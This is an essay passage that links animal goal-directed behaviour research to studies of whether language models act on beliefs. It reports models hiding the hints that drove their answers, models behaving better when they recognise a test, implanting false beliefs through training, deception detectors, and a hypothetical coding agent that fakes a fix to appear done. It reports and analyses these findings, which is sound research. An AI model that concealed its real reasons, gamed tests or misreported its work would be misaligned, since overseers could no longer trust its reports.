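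Other results are more encouraging for the theory. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, thought that laboratory training was too short and too unlike everyday life, so they put a gold-hunting game on people's own phones. On the third or tenth day, players got a message saying that their warehouse was full and they couldn't keep any more gold that day. In the researchers' statistical model, visits to the game fell to about 12% of the previous day's level after short training, but only to 23% and 28% in two groups with long training. This is evidence of a shift towards habit, although a separate index of how far each person adjusted did not differ between short and long training.

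Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, found signs of habit in the first moments of a response. Participants practised moving a figure through a maze 200 or 600 times, then learned that two of the keys swapped functions when the figure was a different colour. They were more likely to press the old key at first after 600 rounds of practice than after 200, but they usually corrected themselves within about two seconds. This may explain why other tests miss the effect of practice, since a participant with time to think can stop a habit before it shows.

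### Are the criteria too harsh?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. If an animal fails a test, some other assumption may be wrong. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and describe their criteria as practical guides and not proofs. In one of their examples, rats learn when hungry to press for sugar solution, and a researcher then makes them thirsty instead. They don't adjust their pressing unless they have tried the solution while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that the pressing had nothing to do with belief or desire, when the rats just hadn't learned what the solution was worth to a thirsty animal.

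The snack experiments show the same difficulty in people. If researchers wrongly think they have removed a desire, they will mistake an act done on purpose for a habit. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the general point that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. This is a reason to vary the value of the outcome and the effect of the act separately, as the two criteria require.

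Allen and Bekoff also suggested that the chicks might have had the relevant belief. The chicks reached the retreating cup on roughly 30% of trials, which might have been enough to maintain a belief that approaching brings food. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson cite a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal because it had always come before food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the pigeon gradually stopped. The signal was then followed by food again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through two such cycles in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief, but it restored the pecking instead.

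That is a strong reply about the pigeon, but it applies less clearly to the chicks. When only the cup moved, each chick improved and then got worse, as the pigeon's cycle might lead us to expect. But Hershberger thought these chicks were torn between the cup and the tape that marked where they could reach the cup.

A further objection is that beliefs and similar states might affect behaviour without any reasoning about means and ends. A predator's "search image" of its prey, for example, might represent the prey even if the predator's movements fail both criteria. Heyes and Dickinson ask how we could tell such a state from one that represents nothing. The usefulness of the behaviour doesn't settle this, because evolution can make an animal's behaviour look rational in its normal surroundings whether or not the animal reasons. They conclude that we have to put the animal in unusual situations,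 such as an alley with a retreating cup. This is a good way to look for evidence of a belief, but it doesn't show that animals that fail the test have no beliefs.

### Does the rat press in order to get food?

A rat that meets both criteria presses the lever less when pressing no longer brings food or when the rat no longer wants the food. This is much like the sensitivity to content that Ana has and the falling climber lacks. Like Ana, the rat can also be wrong, acting as if something works when it doesn't. In the devaluation test, rats that still like the food press the lever more than the others do, even though it delivers nothing.

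A dispositionalist can accept all of this. On Stalnaker's formula, the rat believes that pressing brings food because it is disposed to do what would satisfy its desires if pressing did bring food. But the experiments make it unlikely that this disposition depends only on the results of past presses. Both groups of rats in the 1981 experiments had the same history with the lever, so those results cannot explain why one group pressed less. The rats in that group must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food. Ana fails to do this when she sits shivering beside her switch. Describing the rats' dispositions can show that they combined the two pieces of learning, but a causal account seems better able to explain how.

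Something less than a belief may still explain what the rat does. According to *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009), theories that use only associations can capture what belief and desire explain. The thought of food might prompt the act that used to bring it, or the thought of the act might make the rat think of food. But such an association need not involve a belief, since the thought of salt may make someone think of pepper even if they believe nothing about how the two are related. If the rat's association weakened whenever food came without a press, the rat could also pass the contingency test without representing pressing as the *cause* of the food.

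A rat might instead have such a belief by having an association. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons for acting in one kind of situation without being able to use the same information everywhere. She requires that the animal be able to make mistakes, and that its reasons depend on one another as beliefs and desires do. The rats come close to meeting both conditions. They can press a lever that no longer works, and how they use their knowledge of the lever depends on what they want. I think this is enough to say that they press in order to get food, although they may understand much less about how pressing gets it than Ana does about how a switch heats a house.

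## Experiments on whether AI systems act on what they represent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that times out on slow requests after 30 seconds. The agent opens a settings file, changes the timeout from 30 to 120 seconds and says the problem is solved. But the program never reads that file, so it still times out after 30 seconds. It seems natural to explain the edit the way we explained why Ana flipped the switch, by a false belief about what the act would achieve.

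Researchers who study rats have to infer what an animal has learned from its behavior. Researchers studying an AI system can also record and alter its internal activity, and restart it from exactly the same point. This gives them more ways to find out whether the system has something that works like a belief, and whether it acted on it.

### Probing, intervention and behavioural tests

Researchers use probing to find out what information a language model's activations carry. Activations are the numbers the model calculates at each layer. Friedman and Duede (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Researchers give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and record the activations at one layer. They then train a separate, simpler program, called a probe, to classify the sentences as true or false from the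 activations alone. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations must carry information about truth or about something that usually goes with truth.

It is often hard to tell whether a probe has found a representation of truth or of something that correlates with it. A probe for "widely believed by experts" would sort most sentences the same way as a probe for "true". Some early probes that worked on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not", though later ones have done better. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so its accuracy doesn't show that the information affects what the model does.

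Researchers test whether the information a model represents affects its behaviour by changing its activations, the weights that produce them, or its training data, and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. In an example from The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, researchers found the layers that mattered most for a model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited the model so that its answer became Rome. Woodward's interventionism requires changing one thing without changing others, which is difficult.

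In behavioural tests, researchers vary what they tell a system or ask it to do and record the results, without examining its inner workings. They can test any system this way, including commercial models they cannot inspect, but they have to guess at the steps that led to an act.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a representation inside a language model should meet to count as a belief:

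- Accuracy: representations of this kind are mostly true, at least on subjects where we would expect the system to be right.
- Coherence: they fit together. If the coding agent represents "this file sets the timeout" as true, it should represent the opposite as false.
- Uniformity: the system represents things as true in the same way whatever the subject, whether it is software or cookery.
- Use: the representations guide what the system does.

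A system can meet these conditions to different degrees, and it can meet the accuracy condition even if some of its beliefs are false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many structures in a model are likely to be roughly coherent, so coherence alone cannot show which of them are its beliefs. Uniformity helps because researchers who can read a model's beliefs about one subject could then read its beliefs about others.

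Use matters most for explaining actions. The coding agent might have an accurate and coherent representation of which file the program reads, and still edit the wrong file because that representation had no effect on what it did. But use is not quite enough, because a representation of where the settings file is will guide the edit whatever the agent's purpose. To meet the connection requirement, a representation must guide the edit by linking it to the timeout.

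Friedman and Duede add that a representation could guide action without being a belief. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea of acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a host who expects thirty guests may cook for forty. Because acceptance can depend on the stakes, while belief should depend on evidence, they suggest varying the two separately, which probes alone cannot do. The test is imperfect because people also double-check things they believe when a mistake would be serious.

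### Logging what a system believes and wants

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and desires. A researcher who knows only that the idea of a war is active in a system cannot tell whether the system believes there is a war, fears one or is trying to start one. Chalmers challenges researchers to build a tool for "thought logging", which would use the facts about how a system computes to list its attitudes over time.

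The Decoder gives a sample log for a chess program whose goal is to win. The program judges, with a confidence of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to a certain square. It then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. The judgement is a means-end belief. A log for the coding agent might likewise show the goal of lengthening the timeout, the belief that editing the file would do so, and then the edit.

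Like the party planner's memory stream, such a log would not by itself show which belief the agent acted on. If the agent also believed that the edit would silence a warning about an outdated setting, the log would list both beliefs. Chalmers suggests that a fuller log could record the system's reasons and the mechanisms behind its attitudes. That would help, but someone building the log would first need to know what makes a belief the one the system acted on.

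According to The Decoder, Chalmers thinks existing methods supply only parts of such a log. Probes mostly show that activations correlate with facts. Experiments like the Eiffel Tower one show that a representation affects the output, but each covers only one case, and the results can depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should begin with behaviour. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience: John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. For a language model, Friedman and Duede recommend varying its training, its standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it has available.

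One of Friedman and Duede's examples is a model writing a rhyming couplet. Researchers found that the model had settled on a word to end the line while another rhyming word still influenced what it wrote. This might suggest that the model lacked the commitment to its choice that someone with a real intention would have. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a second plan in reserve. We would have to see how the model behaves when its first plan fails before deciding what the second word's influence means.

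These experiments give good reason to think that researchers can't interpret a probe's results without behavioural evidence. But an agent could behave the same way whichever of two beliefs it acted on, and researchers may then have to examine its internal states to tell which belief it was.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a language model can come to believe something false. They took 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and tried to implant them in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: stating the false fact in the model's instructions, editing the stored numbers that seemed to hold the true fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the false fact were true.

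One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Instructions and training both led the model to rely on all but the most absurd false facts in tasks like these, but editing the stored numbers mostly failed to do so.

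The two successful methods differed under pressure. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue with it over four turns. The model that had only read the false fact in its instructions often gave it up, while the trained model usually kept it. More reasoning also did little to make the trained model reject the false fact. In one run, a trained Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

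The oven code looks like an action based on a false means-end belief, since setting an oven to 450°F is a good way to bake a cake only if the implanted fact is true. A sceptic could say that the training merely made the number 450 more likely to follow the word "cake". The maintenance budget is harder to explain this way, because the model had to work out how hotter ovens would affect wear and repairs.

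Some results were mixed. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model resembles Geraldine, whose view of whether her son smokes depends on the situation. As in her case, we can explain the model's answer to a physics problem by a belief in the false law only if we add that the belief did not guide it in every situation.

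The probe results did not always match the model's behaviour. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the false facts as true, including those that the model had only read in its instructions and readily gave up when challenged. Someone relying on these probes would have overestimated how firmly the model held those claims. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to detect implanted falsehoods in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted by training. Even a successful detection does not prove that the model disbelieved the claim, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might respond to traces of that.

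Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every false fact. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, and placed a labelled slot stating the relevant fact before each document. They then put new false facts in the slot, such as "New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas", and gave the model related tasks. An answer counted as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the slot or the instructions as its source.

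On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers met this standard. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, none of which were in the test. When the original model answered in line with a false fact, its answer nearly always included the fact's source, which looks more like acceptance than belief.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for relying on the fact without naming its source. As they point out, this could simply teach it not to mention the source. They therefore used a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into words, and checked how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared as the model answered. These words appeared often when the original model dealt with a false fact. When the trained models dealt with a false fact, the words appeared hardly more often than when they dealt with a true one. This suggests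 that the trained models were not internally marking the fact as false, though they could fail to do so without believing it.

A good intervention should also have effects that depend on what the belief is about. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to hold positive or negative beliefs about themselves. Models meant to believe they were worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than models meant to believe they were worthy. In the first four sets of models, the difference was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 to 7.9 points for two other pairs of beliefs. A generally negative outlook would not explain why beliefs about worth had the larger effect.

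Other predictions failed. How confident and trusting the models were, and whether they gave up on hard problems, depended on whether the belief was positive or negative, but not on which belief it was. Models with positive beliefs were also more likely to accept an unfavourable division, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Some effects of the training therefore fit the content of a particular belief, while others look more like a change of mood.

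### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Someone who says there is a 30% chance of rain but acts as if rain were certain may not have told us what they believe, or they may strongly dislike getting wet. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether models act on the probabilities they state without knowing what the models want. They gave four model versions descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide. They used four medical tasks with 200 cases each and repeated each case five times.

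If the stated probability includes everything the model took into account about whether the patient is ill, its decision should tell us nothing more about that. In symbols:

P(ill | stated probability, decision) = P(ill | stated probability)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. If it diagnoses the illness in 50 of them, about 15 of those 50 should be ill, provided the stated probability includes all the information behind the diagnoses. If instead 20 of those 50 are ill, and only 10 of the other 50, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated probability left out. As the stated probability rises, the model should also move steadily towards decisions that are better if the patient is ill.

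In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decision contained information about who was ill that its stated probability left out. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and for DeepSeek R1. The decisions clearly tracked the stated probabilities in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in only one.

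Yamin and colleagues present this as a way to test Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. They acknowledge that a model could pass both tests without holding the belief it states, for example if it were sophisticated enough to misreport its beliefs consistently. The tests also assume that the value of each decision depends only on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise, a model's preference for certain decisions given certain descriptions could explain any pattern of decisions.

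Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single degree of belief could predict many different responses. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who the werewolf is in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked nine models for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions. They then estimated the degree of belief *z* that best explained some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For a decision between two options, the formula was:

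logit P(choosing the act) = α + β × logit(*z*), where β is greater than 0

The logit of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Under the formula, a higher degree of belief therefore always makes the act more likely. The parameter α describes how readily a model chooses the act, and β describes how sharply its choice depends on *z*.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the model's other responses combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

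The experiment also varied the stakes. Suppose a bet wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. If the event has probability *p*, the average gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), so the bet is worth taking when *p* is above one third. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a bet, as a warning about how serious each kind of error would be, and as an instruction to act above a probability of one third. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was a bet. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to using the right threshold in every version.

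Ana and Bea were hard to tell apart because it is difficult to distinguish a weak belief from a strong desire. Smolin and Wilder reduce this difficulty by stating the payoffs. They also tell the model how each choice leads to its payoff, so the results are good evidence that a belief about the situation can guide capable models' choices, but a weaker test of whether the models form their own means-end beliefs. Every decision takes a single step, whereas a coding agent has to find a series of steps to finish the job.

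### Changing a signal that the situation is a test

Models sometimes recognise that researchers are testing them, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. If a model's belief that it is being tested explains its good behaviour, removing the belief should change the behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger cite work by Tim Hua and colleagues on steering such models to act as they would in ordinary use. Broadly, researchers look for a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies recognising a test, weaken or strengthen that pattern, and compare the model's behaviour before and after.

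A change in behaviour would be evidence that the pattern helps produce that behaviour, though researchers would have to check that altering something unrelated by a similar amount did not have the same effect. Even then, the pattern might mean only that the situation looks artificial or that someone is watching, rather than "this is a test".

Sutradhar and Roger tried a gentler method, using their labelled slot for statements about whether the situation was a test. In their first experiments, this did not clearly work better than putting the same words in the model's ordinary instructions. They do not claim that the model believed the statements, because it might have been going along with them.

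### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but that reasoning may include a consideration that made no difference to what the model did. The coding agent may write "this file sets the timeout, so I'll change it here" and have acted on a different belief, just as Adrian is wrong when he sincerely says that he gave Betty money to help her. The selection requirement therefore applies to models too, because a model may have had several considerations available.

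In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for their answers and did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

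Later in 2025 the evaluation organisation METR followed this up with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them. The written reasoning nearly always showed that the model was using the hint. So written reasoning may leave out a simple influence more easily than a complicated one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly say that models of that time could do much less when they could not write out their reasoning, but warn that future models may have less need to write it out.

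A model that doesn't mention a hint has not necessarily given a false reason. The hint might have caused the answer without being something the model acted on, just as the climber's thought affected his grip. Researchers can test whether the reasons a model does give affect its answer by changing the written reasoning and letting the model continue from there.

Smolin and Wilder did something close to this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model start reasoning about the same case five separate times, then sampled several answers from each start. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a case depended on which reasoning it had started from. The reasoning therefore affected the answers, but the five pieces of reasoning differed in many ways, so the experiment does not show which consideration mattered.

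### Unknown goals

The coding agent's edit has more than one possible explanation. The agent may have wanted to fix the timeout and believed that the file controlled it, or it may have known that the program never reads the file but wanted to look as if it had done the work. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent, and that we therefore have to compare an agent with some standard of what a rational one would believe and do.

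Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this problem is worse for language models than for animals. We can usually guess that an animal wants to eat, mate, fight or escape, and then infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure both what it wants and what it believes. This is especially serious for research on deception, their subject. To test a deception detector, researchers need clear examples of a model deceiving someone, and they can identify those only if they already know what the model believes and wants.

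Role-play adds to the difficulty. In one test, the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret agent guarding a facility. When the president asked whether the documents there were safe, it lied, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if it were writing a story. It seems doubtful that it was trying to deceive anyone. In another test, the instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think that these instructions really changed what the model believed. If so, its claim to be Qwen was mistaken but not a lie.

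They suggest that studying agents that use tools may help, because these agents' actions can contradict what they say. If the coding agent says that the file controls the timeout but changes the setting somewhere else when it needs the fix to work, its action is better evidence of its belief than its words are. Even so, they warn that behaviour in realistic settings has many possible explanations.

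Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee that an agent will honestly report what it believes. Suppose engineers reward an agent for saying correctly whether pieces of code work. An honest agent would report what it believes about the code. Another agent might report what the engineers would conclude. If the engineers are always right during training, both agents give the same answers and get the same rewards. Their answers differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineers to notice.

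The theorem applies if the engineers' judgements are correct throughout training but wrong in some situation outside it, and if the training method does not favour any agent over another that does equally well in training. Such a method may produce the agent that predicts the engineers' judgements. A related theorem covers the case where the engineers make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict. In that case, every agent capable enough to get the best possible reward will predict their judgements instead of being honest.

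To simplify, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world using the same set of facts, that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that each question is only about the value of one of those facts. Real cases may be harder, since an agent might not describe the world in the same terms as we do.

The result is also more limited than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training cannot guarantee an honest agent, though the training may still produce one. It covers only methods that depend on the agent's behavior, so it does not rule out using evidence from inside the agent. The result still means that training an agent on correct answers does not ensure that it will tell us truthfully why it edited a file.

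### Testing the coding agent

To find out whether the agent edited the file in order to fix the timeout, we could start many copies of it from the moment just before the edit and change one thing at a time. Suppose the edit would also silence the warning about an outdated setting. There are then at least three possible explanations. The agent may have been trying to fix the timeout, trying to silence the warning, or simply doing what usually comes next in examples of people fixing timeouts.

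We should vary the agent's goal, its belief about the link between the file and the timeout, and the routes open to it. Varying the goal and the link follows designs psychologists use with rats. The table shows the results we would expect.

| Change | If the edit is for the timeout | If the edit is for the warning | If the edit is only a familiar step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says the timeout no longer matters | It leaves the file alone | It edits the file | It may still edit the file |
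| It learns that the program reads a different file | It edits the different file | It edits the original file | It probably edits the original file |
| Someone turns off the warning | It edits the file | It leaves the file alone | It edits the file |
| The file is locked, but an unusual command sets the timeout | It uses the command | It looks for another way to silence the warning | It gets stuck or keeps trying the file |

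We have to change what the agent has read about the program, not just how the program works. If we secretly connected the program to the settings file, the agent should make the same edit as before, because its belief would be the same. A model's output varies by chance, so we would also have to run each version many times and compare how often the agent edits the file.

If the agent has that goal and believes that the file controls the timeout, a dispositional account predicts the pattern in the timeout column. It also predicts that the agent will say so if asked, and will look for another explanation when the program still gives up after 30 seconds. Interpretationists and teleologists expect the same pattern, and none of the three accounts has to predict anything about the agent's inner workings.

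A causal account also predicts that, in the original run, something in the agent that represented the file as controlling the timeout helped to produce the edit. If we reran that moment and changed only this representation, the agent should leave the file alone or choose another one. Changing what it represented about the warning should make no difference. A representationalist like Fodor would also expect to find a distinct representation with this content, ideally one that a probe could detect in other tasks.

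The behavioural tests could therefore show what the edit was for without showing which philosophical account is right. The strongest evidence that the agent was trying to fix the timeout would be that it dropped the edit when the goal changed, moved to the right file when it learned about the link, and used a command it was unlikely to have seen in training. Any one of these results alone would be weaker evidence. For example, the agent might drop the edit just because the new request no longer looked like the ones that usually lead to it.

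A backup purpose could mislead us here, as it could with Ana. If we told the agent that the timeout no longer mattered, it might still edit the file, but to silence the warning. We would then learn more by changing the two representations separately in the original run than by changing the user's request.

Slocum and colleagues ran part of such a test when they changed what a model took to be the right baking temperature and asked it for oven code. They did not vary the model's goal or give it another way to achieve that goal. Smolin and Wilder varied the payoffs, and so the goal, but told the model what each choice would achieve. An experiment could combine these designs by training models on false documents about which file a program reads, then varying the user's request and the other ways to change the program's timeout.
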